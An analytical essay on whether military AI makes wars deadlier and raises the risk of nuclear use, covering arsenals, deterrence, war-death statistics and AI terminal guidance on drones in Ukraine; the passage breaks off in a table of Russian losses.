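# Will AI make wars deadlier, and does that raise the risk of nuclear use?

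## The question and the background it needs

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, three days after it bombed Hiroshima. Nuclear-armed states have fought many wars in the eighty-one years since, including a few against each other.

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become ordinary military equipment. In the wars of 2022 to 2026, armed forces have used it to steer drones onto vehicles in Ukraine, to help pick targets in Gaza and Iran, and to sort intelligence for commanders. Each of those wars has involved at least one state with nuclear weapons: Russia in Ukraine, Israel in Gaza, and Israel and the United States in Iran. None has led to nuclear use, meaning the detonation of a nuclear weapon against an enemy in war. This definition includes a single small warhead fired at a column of tanks but excludes tests, threats and alerts.

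The worry connecting these two facts is that AI will make war deadlier, and that deadlier war will sooner or later turn nuclear. This worry contains at least four separate claims.

### The argument in four premises

1. AI raises the number of people killed per war, or the number of wars.
2. Deadlier or more frequent wars involving nuclear-armed states raise the chance of nuclear use.
3. AI also weakens the conditions that have so far prevented nuclear use.
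4. The record since 1945 does not rule this out.

Each premise can be false on its own. AI might not raise the death toll. A drone that hits its intended tank may replace an artillery barrage that would have destroyed the houses nearby, and an army that finds targets faster may win sooner.

AI might make wars deadlier without changing the nuclear risk much, because the death toll is a poor guide to that risk. Very few people died in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which many historians regard as the closest the world has come to nuclear war, and enemy fire killed only one of them, an American pilot. The wars in the Congo after 1996 killed enormous numbers of people, but no nuclear-armed state came close to using its nuclear weapons over them. The risk seems to depend more on who is fighting and what they stand to lose.

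The claim about weakened restraints does not depend on the claims about deaths. If software could find submarines that now hide successfully, or if it passed a false warning to a president, nuclear risk would rise even if conventional wars became no deadlier. AI could also lower the risk, since better sensors might expose a false alarm sooner. Eighty-one years without nuclear use put some limit on how high the yearly risk can have been. If that limit is low enough, the risk would stay small even if it doubled. But nearly all of those years passed before armies had modern AI.

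Some simple arithmetic shows how the pieces fit. When the probabilities are small, the chance of nuclear use in a given year is roughly

P ≈ N × q + a

where N is the number of wars and crises per year that involve nuclear-armed states, q is the average chance that one of them ends in nuclear use, and a is the chance of use by accident at a time when there is no crisis. More frequent wars raise N. Deadlier wars, if they matter, raise q. Weaker restraints raise q or a.

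In an invented example, one such war occurs every two years (N = 0.5), each has a 1-in-200 chance of turning nuclear (q = 0.005), and the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 2,000 (a = 0.0005). The yearly risk is 0.3 per cent. If AI doubles the number of wars, the risk rises to 0.55 per cent. If AI also halves the chance that each war turns nuclear, perhaps because leaders see more clearly what the other side is doing, the risk returns to 0.3 per cent. Evidence that AI makes war more common or more lethal therefore does not by itself show whether AI raises the risk of nuclear use. The effects on N, q and a need separate estimates, and they may partly cancel.

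### The nine nuclear-armed states

Nine states held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and waiting to be dismantled. In the table, "deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and "usable" warheads include both these and the ones in storage.

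| State | First test | Deployed | Usable | Total, with retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | unknown | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

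These figures are less exact than they look, because governments keep most of the numbers secret and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Analysts work from satellite pictures, official statements and guesses at how much plutonium and enriched uranium each state has made. Russia and the United States together hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. They also own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, which are mounted on missiles and ready to launch.

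Whether arsenals are growing depends on which warheads one counts. The world total fell by 54 during 2025 because Russia and the United States are still dismantling old warheads. The usable stockpile rose by about 130, the ninth yearly rise in a row according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The figure of 130 calls for some caution, because 91 of those warheads are Russian and come largely from Kristensen and Korda revising their estimate of Russia's shorter-range weapons. The direction is still fairly clear. Dismantling is slowing while new deployments speed up, so SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that the long decline in the world total will soon reverse.

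Nuclear weapons come in two broad classes. Strategic weapons are for striking the enemy's homeland, usually from thousands of kilometres away. Tactical (or non-strategic) weapons are for use against forces in a theatre of war. The United States has about 200 tactical weapons, all B61-12 bombs dropped from aircraft. Probably 100 to 120 of them are at air bases in Europe. Russia has about 1,800, for its ships, aircraft, air defences and army missiles, and normally stores them away from their launchers.

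A tactical nuclear weapon can be more powerful than a strategic one. A crew can set the B61-12, a tactical bomb, to explode with a force anywhere between 0.3 and 50 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The Hiroshima bomb had a force of about 15 kilotons, and one of the American submarine warheads that Kristensen and Korda list as strategic has a force of only 8. The first nuclear use since 1945 could therefore be much smaller than Hiroshima or several times larger, whether the weapon is labeled tactical or strategic.

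### Deterrence and the order to launch

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to make the attacker lose more than it could gain. If an enemy can destroy all of a state's nuclear warheads in a surprise attack, that state has none left to retaliate with, and the enemy has a reason to strike first. The remedy is a second-strike force, which consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate.

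A country can get such a force by hiding it. Britain keeps at least one of its four missile submarines at sea at all times, with about 40 warheads on board, and an attacker who cannot find that submarine cannot prevent retaliation. On land, countries can hide missiles by moving them around the countryside on trucks. Bombers parked on an airfield are much easier to hit. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the damage cut the fleet from around 67 to around 60.

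The alternative to hiding is to launch before the incoming missiles land. The United States and Russia have kept missiles on alert for decades so that they can do this, and the US Department of Defense believes that China is building the same capability. Its 2025 report on China's forces describes satellites that can spot a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command centre in three to four minutes. A leader with hidden submarines has time to find out what has happened before responding, while a leader who launches on warning must decide before the missiles land and rely on the sensors being right. AI could affect both methods, by helping to search for hidden weapons and to interpret sensor data.

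Most nuclear-armed states also use their nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear attacks, so a conventional war can carry nuclear risk. Only China and India formally promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and some analysts doubt that China would keep its promise if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Pakistan and North Korea all keep the option of answering some conventional attacks with nuclear weapons. Russia revised its doctrine in November 2024, which seems to have widened the range of conventional attacks it might answer this way.

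In the United States, only the president can authorise nuclear use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces. Military advisers may advise the president if asked, and must transmit and carry out any order the president gives. The prime minister holds this authority in Britain, and the president holds it in France. India's draft doctrine of 1999 gives it to the prime minister or a designated successor.

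A leader in this position depends on a great deal of machinery. The American network for nuclear warning, command and communications has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Software can affect a launch decision without any authority to launch, by shaping what the leader sees before deciding. The popular fear, however, is of an algorithm that launches a missile by itself. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments have found this scenario fairly easy to disavow, though they have made no formal commitment against it.

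### What military AI does

Outside the nuclear chain of command, armies use a few types of AI, which differ considerably in how much of the work people still do.

Guidance and target recognition software runs on the weapon itself. It has been trained on many images of tanks, trucks or people, and it finds a matching shape in the picture from a drone's camera and keeps the drone pointed at the target as the target moves. Often the pilot still chooses the target on a screen and the software only flies the last stretch. Jamming tends to cut the radio link during that stretch, and a drone without such software usually misses once the link is gone.

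A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or options while a person makes the decision. It takes in far more satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted calls and other reports than any staff could review, and produces, for example, a list of likely targets ranked by importance. It doesn't fire weapons, so it affects the death toll only through the officers who accept or reject its recommendations. The time they spend on each one therefore matters as much as the software's accuracy.

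An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s. It circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals, and dives onto the transmitter. Nobody approves the particular radar it hits. The Harpy doesn't need modern AI to do this, because a radar signal is easy for a machine to recognise. AI could let weapons do the same with targets that are hard to recognise, such as a truck under trees or a man with a rifle.

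People who write about these systems usually sort them by where the human is relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and striking.

- With a person *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until someone approves that attack.
- With a person *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it.
- With people *out of* the loop, no one can step in once the weapon is active.

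The labels are useful, but they describe formal arrangements and are a poor guide to how much control anyone has. An officer who gets a few seconds to approve each name on a long list is in the loop, and so is one who spends an hour on a single strike. A sailor supervising the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, is on the loop, but if the engagement ends before the sailor can react, that differs little in practice from being out of it. A weapon can also change categories within a day, when someone flips a switch or a radio signal is lost.

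A military can also own such software without being able to fight with it. Perry World House calls AI a general-purpose technology and argues that militaries usually gain more from working technology into training, doctrine and routine than from inventing it. If that is right, two armies with the same model could get very different results, and progress in commercial AI will reach the battlefield unevenly and with a delay.

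### Arms control in late 2026

Meanwhile, the agreements that limited nuclear arsenals are lapsing. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the two governments stopped publishing the official data they had released under it. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its central limits while the two sides worked on a replacement. President Donald Trump turned him down, and no negotiations had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial sharply critical of Trump. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, though even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of what Russia or the United States has now. France announced in March that it would build more warheads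 and stop disclosing how many it has. In May the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which 191 states have agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and work towards disarmament, ended without an agreed document for the third time running. The first draft referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, but negotiators had dropped the reference by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it, announced no arms-control talks and left the wars in Ukraine and Iran out of their declaration.

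## What it means for a war to be deadlier

A weapon can become deadlier while the wars fought with it kill fewer people. "Deadlier" has at least five meanings, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

- Deaths per attack: how many people one shot, bomb or drone kills on average.
- Deaths per soldier exposed: the chance that someone at the front dies in a day, a month or a year there.
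- Deaths per war: the total from the first shot to the ceasefire.
- Deaths per year worldwide: the total for all wars under way.
- The civilian share: the fraction of the dead who were not fighting.

Armies and manufacturers mostly report on single attacks, because those are the easiest to test and count. But the claim that AI raises the number of people killed is about deaths per war and per year, which depend on much more than the results of single attacks.

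The civilian share of deaths can be misleading on its own. Suppose a war would have killed 10,000 people, 3,000 of them civilians, and more precise weapons cut the toll to 5,000, including 2,500 civilians. The civilian share rises from 30 to 50 per cent, even though 500 fewer civilians die. The share is also often unknown. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg, who compile a yearly count of war deaths, warn that it is especially uncertain where armies shell and bomb cities.

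A simple identity connects the other measures:

yearly deaths = wars under way × people exposed per war × yearly death rate among them

In a hypothetical world, four wars each expose 500,000 people to the fighting and kill 2 per cent of them a year. That is 10,000 deaths per war and 40,000 in total. New weapons then let armies fight with a quarter of the people but double the death rate among those who remain, so each war exposes 125,000 people and kills 5,000 a year. If lower losses also tempt governments into three times as many wars, the twelve wars together kill 60,000 people a year. War has then become less deadly measured by deaths per war, which have halved, but deadlier measured by the death rate among those exposed, which has doubled, and by total deaths, which have risen by half.

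The result also depends on which deaths one counts. Between 1990 and 2017, countries at war averaged 54.7 battle deaths a year per 100,000 inhabitants, according to *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations*. Their civilian death rate from all causes was 1,355 per 100,000, against 962 in countries without conflict. That gap is about seven times the battle death rate. Some of the gap is due to poor countries having more wars, but hunger and disease clearly kill many people who aren't counted as battle deaths.

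### The Gatling gun and Dupuy's dispersed armies

Richard Gatling patented a hand-cranked, rapid-firing gun in 1862, during the American Civil War. He later wrote that he had hoped to save lives with it. He reasoned that if one man with a machine could do the work of a hundred, countries would need much smaller armies. Far fewer men would then face battle and disease, which killed about twice as many soldiers in the Civil War as combat did. In terms of the identity, Gatling expected the number of people exposed to fall by more than the death rate rose.

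Armies grew instead. In the First World War, governments mobilised more than 60 million men and armed them with machine guns far better than Gatling's. Even if one gun does the work of a hundred men, a government has no reason to send fewer men when the enemy has the same gun. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he warned that automation through AI could likewise make war deadlier, even though people expect bloodless battles between robots.

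Trevor Dupuy, a US Army colonel who became a military historian, found that better weapons have not meant higher losses in battle. He scored weapons from the sword to the hydrogen bomb on a lethality index. He multiplied a weapon's rate of fire by the number of men one shot could hit and the chance that a hit would put a man out of action, with further factors for range, accuracy and reliability. The index assumes that the targets stand packed together in the open. A machine gun of the Second World War scores roughly a hundred times as high as an eighteenth-century musket.

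Soldiers also spread out, however. Dupuy estimates in *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* (1980) that an ancient army had about 10 square metres of ground per man, a Napoleonic army about 200, a First World War army about 2,500 and a Second World War army more than 27,000. Artillery improved even faster than infantry weapons, and trenches, armour and concealment offset some of the difference. The share of an army killed, wounded or missing after a day of battle fell from well over a tenth in the seventeenth century to a few per cent or less in the Second World War.

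The daily rate makes modern war look less deadly than it is, though. Napoleon's battles usually lasted a day or two, while the battle of Verdun in 1916 lasted about ten months, and a low daily rate over ten months can add up to far more dead. Armies also take time to adapt. French infantry were still attacking in dense lines in August 1914, and about 27,000 French soldiers died on August 22 alone.

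Scharre is right that Gatling's forecast failed, but it failed because governments raised enormous armies and kept them fighting for years. Predicting future deaths directly from a weapon's killing power is a similar mistake, because it leaves out what soldiers will do to stay alive. It is uncertain whether spreading out will protect them as well as it has before. It works against shells and machine-gun fire, which cover an area, but probably works less well against a drone that can follow one soldier into a dugout.

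### A few wars cause most of the deaths

Deaths per war vary far more than weapon performance does. The median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) takes these figures from the Correlates of War, a standard dataset. The dataset includes 38 wars between states from 1946 on, which killed an average of 93,334 people in battle. Together, they killed about 3.5 million, roughly a fifth of the Second World War's toll.

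Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist, proposed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this with modern methods and found that it fits wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with α at about 1.53. The chance that a war above this threshold exceeds it k times over is then

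k^(−(α − 1)) = k^(−0.53)

So about 30 per cent of these wars pass 70,000 battle deaths (k = 10), and about 9 per cent pass 700,000 (k = 100). Human heights vary far less. Clauset calculates that if they followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

With α below 2, the theoretical average is infinite. The average of past wars never settles, because sooner or later a new giant war raises it. So even if AI made most wars less deadly, a higher chance of a giant war could cancel the benefit. Halving the toll of each of those 38 interstate wars would have spared about 1.8 million people, a tenth of the battle deaths of the Second World War. Raising the chance of one more war of that size by 11 percentage points would cancel that saving. A smaller increase would be enough if the war were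 nuclear and killed more people.

Wars get this large mainly by escalating. In yearly data for 1946 to 2008, Clauset and colleagues found that a civil war's toll was about as likely to grow tenfold from one year to the next as to shrink tenfold. A war's length explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in size. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, whereas wars between states remained at risk of growing further. The final toll therefore depends heavily on decisions to widen or intensify the fighting, and a weapon's hit rate is a poor predictor of those decisions.

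### Whether wars have become less deadly since 1945

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence, including war, has declined over the long run. The best-known evidence is the "long peace" since 1945, in which the great powers have not fought each other in a war on the scale of the two world wars.

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, replied in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate at which states started conflicts, outside the world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Braumoeller found no significant change in how deadly wars were once they had begun. In *Reasons for Skepticism, Part II*, he adds that almost none of the statistical work behind the decline thesis allows for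 chance. A book note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) defends Pinker, objecting that he never claimed a steady fall over centuries, only a jagged and reversible one that came mostly after 1945.

Clauset tested the role of chance directly in work first published in 2018. He kept the starting dates of the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 and gave each war a size drawn at random from the full list of sizes. He repeated this many times to produce imaginary histories in which the risk of a large war never changes. He then searched them for stretches as quiet as the real one after the Second World War began. He counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter of the list.

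The real record has 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The rate halved, but a stretch at least as quiet as the second occurred in about 62 per cent of the imaginary histories, so luck alone could easily have produced it. Clauset estimates that the pattern would have to last about another 100 years after 2003 to count as a statistically significant change. In an interview with Nautilus he put it at 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars at all, the change would become significant only a few decades sooner, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has already ruled that out.

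This test cannot show that nothing changed. With only 95 wars, few of them large, it would miss anything short of a dramatic shift, as Clauset acknowledges. It also uses only the wars' dates and sizes, not who fought or why. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies using other methods that find a break around 1950 or in 1965, along with other candidate dates in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. The spread of dates suggests that the answer depends a good deal on the method and on which wars are included.

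The trend in war deaths also depends on whether one divides by population. World population has grown so much since 1823 that deaths per head would have fallen even if wars had stayed the same size. Clauset objects that dividing by population assumes violence grows in proportion to it, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen bloodier. Still, deaths per head is the right measure of a person's chance of dying in a war. In 2025 it was about 3 per 100,000 people worldwide.

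People have announced the decline of war before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of prediction methods, quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who in 1858 thought it obvious that war was dying out. He cited the nearly forty years of peace before the most recent hostilities of his time.

The rate of large wars halved, but after six decades of data the change could still be due to chance. If AI doubled or halved the rate, we probably couldn't tell from war statistics alone for a very long time.

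### The count for 2025

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden keeps the most widely used record of current wars. It sorts deaths into three categories: state-based conflict, which has a government on at least one side; non-state conflict, which is between groups such as drug cartels; and one-sided violence, which is the killing of civilians by a government or an armed group. It does not count deaths from hunger and disease.

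In 2025 there were 65 state-based conflicts, the most since records began in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* news release. Thirteen of them passed 1,000 battle deaths, the threshold for a war. About 244,600 people died in organised violence of all kinds, including about 76,500 in one-sided violence and about 14,500 in non-state conflict.

PRIO's yearly report, *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026), is based on the same data and gives two totals that seem to clash, about 245,000 "battle-related deaths" in one place and about 153,000 battle deaths in another. The larger number covers all three categories, including massacres, while the smaller covers only state-based conflict. PRIO's catalogue page for the report gives a third figure, more than 255,000, which is probably a mistake because the three categories add up to 244,000 (153,000 + 14,500 + 76,500).

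The rankings also differ, with Uppsala calling 2025 the second-deadliest year since 1994 and PRIO calling it the third-deadliest since the Cold War. Both are right, because only PRIO's ranking includes 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide. The other deadlier year was 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, according to DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026). The death counts are heavy-tailed too. UCDP has recorded 4.2 million deaths since 1989, and Rwanda, Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine account for nearly half, according to Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024).

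*Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) gives a total of about 187,000 deaths for 2024, so deaths rose by about 58,000 in a year. Deaths from one-sided killing rose by 62,000, which more than accounts for the increase.

| Deaths in organised violence | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided killing of civilians | 14,200 | 76,500 |
| Everything else | 172,800 | 168,100 |
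| Total | 187,000 | 244,600 |
| Total without the El Fasher massacre | 187,000 | 184,600 |

The bottom row excludes 60,000 deaths in El Fasher, a city in western Sudan. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, captured the city in October 2025 after an 18-month siege and massacred civilians there. Without this massacre, slightly fewer people would have died in organised violence in 2025 than in 2024.

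The figure of 60,000 is uncertain. It comes from Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab, whose director told a committee of the British parliament that the lab had combined reports from people on the ground, UN figures and Sudanese journalism with satellite images of more than 150 piles that looked like clusters of bodies (Raymond, *Written Testimony*, 2026). The UN human rights office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days and considers the full toll to be significantly higher (UN Geneva, *'Like a scene out of a horror movie'*, 2026).

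ACLED, another organisation that monitors conflicts, counts only about 19,000 deaths in all of Sudan in 2025. Paola Vesco and four other researchers explain the gap in allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026). ACLED leaves out deaths it cannot link to a specific incident and uses the lowest figure when sources disagree. UCDP accepts totals for a whole area or period, and its high estimate for El Fasher is 75,000. Most of the worldwide rise in deaths would disappear under ACLED's rules.

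### How much of the rise could come from AI

AI can explain almost none of the increase from 2024 to 2025. The RSF killed people in El Fasher by methods that don't need AI. It shot them, often in summary executions, and in one case fired heavy weapons into a crowd sheltering in a university dormitory, killing about 500.

ACLED's *Fighting moves to Kordofan as Sudan's east–west divide solidifies* (2025) counted 47 per cent more drone strikes in Sudan in the first eleven months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The Independent's *Officials warn Sudan conflict has been 'abandoned' as war enters fourth year* (2026) reports ACLED's figure of 1,032 civilians killed by air and drone strikes in all of 2025, about 5 per cent of ACLED's total for Sudan. The figure leaves out fighters, but it includes civilians killed by piloted aircraft and by drones under ordinary remote control, so AI's part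 in the civilian deaths must be smaller.

Ukraine is the more plausible place to look for an effect of AI on deaths. The war there killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 per cent of all battle deaths in the world. Bartlett reports that Russian losses rose while Ukrainian losses stayed fairly stable. Drones account for many of these deaths, and some now carry AI guidance, although Scharre said in October 2025 that people still steered most drones remotely. Yearly totals cannot separate the effect of AI guidance from the effects of more drones or more Russian assaults. They also cannot show how many people would have died without AI, so AI may have increased battle deaths in 2025 even though the worldwide total fell.

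If AI guidance had caused one in ten of the deaths in Ukraine, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be about 9,500 people, or 4 per cent of the world total. UCDP first counted almost 160,000 deaths worldwide for 2024 and has since added about 27,000 as more evidence came in. An effect of 9,500 deaths is smaller than that revision, so nobody could find it in the world totals. Evidence about AI and lethality has to come from particular weapons and campaigns.

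The wars in Sudan and the Congo have little bearing on nuclear risk. The eight conflicts between states, the most since 1946, matter more because at least one nuclear-armed state fought in seven of them: Russia against Ukraine; Israel against Iran, Syria and Yemen; the United States and Britain against Yemen's Houthis; Pakistan against Afghanistan; and India against Pakistan, both of which have nuclear weapons. The eighth was between Thailand and Cambodia.

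## Lethality per attack: what AI guidance adds to drones

Small drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, yet most attacks with them fail. A typical attack drone carries an explosive charge and often costs a few hundred dollars. Soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone because the pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Ukrainian pilots estimated that only 10 to 15 per cent of missions with cheap FPV drones succeed, and that even very skilled pilots usually manage 30 to 50 per cent. They were interviewed for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

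### Why most drones miss

An FPV pilot usually steers by radio, which the enemy can jam by broadcasting noise on the drone's frequencies. The noise drowns out the pilot's commands, the video or both. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 60 km/h takes up to 18 seconds to cross that distance, with nobody steering it. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too.

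The link can also fail without jamming. Hills and buildings block radio signals, so the pilot may lose the video as the drone descends towards a target behind a ridge.

Pilots make mistakes as well. An FPV drone doesn't stabilise itself the way a consumer camera drone does, so the pilot has to control its tilt, turn and thrust by hand. The signal can lag by two to three seconds, and in that time a truck moving at 40 km/h travels 22 to 33 metres.

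### What the software does

AI terminal guidance is software on the drone that steers the last stretch of the flight. CSIS describes two Ukrainian systems, the VGI-9 and a module from a company called The Fourth Law. Put together, their descriptions give this sequence:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by video. If jamming starts on the way, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side.
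2. The pilot finds a target on the screen and marks it. On The Fourth Law's module this takes one switch, and a red square appears around the target.
3. One program follows the marked object from each video frame to the next, while another steers the drone towards it.
4. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections. If it fails, the drone flies on and strikes without the pilot.

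The drone processes all images on board, so its final approach needs no radio signal that an enemy could jam. The Fourth Law's module is a camera and a small computer board, and costs about $50 to $100. The company's TFL-1 system steers the drone for the final 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. A pilot can therefore mark a tank before the drone comes within 300 metres of it, where a portable jammer would cut the radio link.

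The software will probably steer the drone into a tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin, so the crew may survive. It can also lose its target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Stepanenko works for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that tracks the fighting daily.

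A person chooses the target for this kind of drone, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But once the link is lost, that person may be unable to call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the truck.

Russia's V2U drone probably chooses its own targets. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but no equipment that would let an operator control the drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes from this and from the drone's behaviour in combat that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous drone, and has kept using it despite civilian casualties. Terminal guidance makes a drone more likely to hit a chosen target. A drone like the V2U also needs no pilot, so the number of trained pilots no longer limits the number of attacks, but nobody checks whether the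 software has mistaken a civilian vehicle for a military one.

### From 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of attack drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

CSIS also describes this as a three- to fourfold gain, which doesn't quite match its own ranges. Those give a gain of between 3.5 times (70 ÷ 20) and 8 times (80 ÷ 10), or 5 times at the midpoints (75 ÷ 15). CSIS also says that one or two drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine, which implies an old success rate of 11 to 13 per cent and a gain of about six or seven times.

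Very skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so the software would multiply their success rate by only 1.4 to 2.7. It therefore helps beginners most. Soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, so an army can use many more pilots.

The evidence for the 70 to 80 per cent figure is thin. It comes from interviews with the Ukrainian military and with companies, some of which sell these systems. CSIS reports that several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the figure, but it cites no trials or flight records. It is also unclear which flights the interviewees counted. Terminal guidance can't help a drone that crashes before its pilot sees a target, so if 40 of 100 drones are lost on the way, no more than 60 can hit.

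This seems to have been a problem in practice. Stepanenko reports that one Ukrainian manufacturer still called the technology "raw" in May 2025, after testing such drones for almost two years. The manufacturer struggled to get the small quadcopters close enough to a Russian target for the guidance to work. Their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, whereas CSIS gives an average of 1 kilometre in combat. The CSIS estimate may therefore describe drones that got near their targets in fairly good conditions, and the average gain along the whole front is probably smaller.

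If the estimate is roughly right, even a modest number of guided drones could add many hits. Suppose 20 of 100 drones have the software and hit 75 per cent of the time, while the other 80 hit 15 per cent of the time. The total would be 27 hits (15 + 12), compared with 15 if none had the software.

### The drone share of casualties

Drones caused less than 10 per cent of casualties in the Ukraine war in 2022 and up to 80 per cent in 2025, according to a French Institute of International Relations report cited in Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Roman Kostenko, a member of Ukraine's parliament, told the New York Times in March 2025 that the share was about 70 per cent. Molloy puts it at about 80 per cent for the period to mid-2026 in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army.

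President Volodymyr Zelensky has attributed a higher share of Russian losses to drones, 96 per cent in March 2026. The figure comes from a government programme that awards points to units for hits confirmed on video. *Over 35,000 confirmed russian losses*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists 33,988 Russians killed or seriously wounded by drones that month and 1,363 by artillery.

These are a warring government's figures, and the method favours drones because an attack drone carries a camera and a shell does not. Kabachynskyi (2026), writing for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, acknowledges that some losses to artillery and small arms go unverified. If other weapons actually caused three times as many casualties as the programme recorded, the drone share would be 89 per cent. It would fall to 80 per cent only if they caused about six times as many. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former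 Ukrainian defence minister, also puts the drone share at about 95 per cent, but *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports this as a share of strikes, not casualties.

None of these figures is about AI. They include drones that pilots steered by hand all the way to the target, drones on cables, and large drones that drop bombs.

### Whether drones have raised the total

A rise in drones' share of casualties doesn't show that more people are being killed or wounded, because drones may be replacing artillery. If artillery causes 80 casualties and drones 20 in one year, and artillery causes 8 and drones 72 in the next, the drone share rises from 20 to 90 per cent while the total falls from 100 to 80. Drones have clearly replaced some artillery fire, since Ukraine came to rely on FPV drones partly because it was short of shells.

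Euromaidan Press' *Russia now loses more soldiers than it recruits* gives yearly totals of Russian losses, based on daily reports from Ukraine's General Staff. The estimates of deaths are less certain than the totals.

| Year | Russian killed and wounded | Estimated killed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 106,000 | 27,000 |
| 2023 | 253,000 | 77,000 |
| 2024 | 430,000 | 150,000 |
| 2025 | 418,000 | 182,000 |
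| 2026 (projected) | 390,000 | 260,000 |

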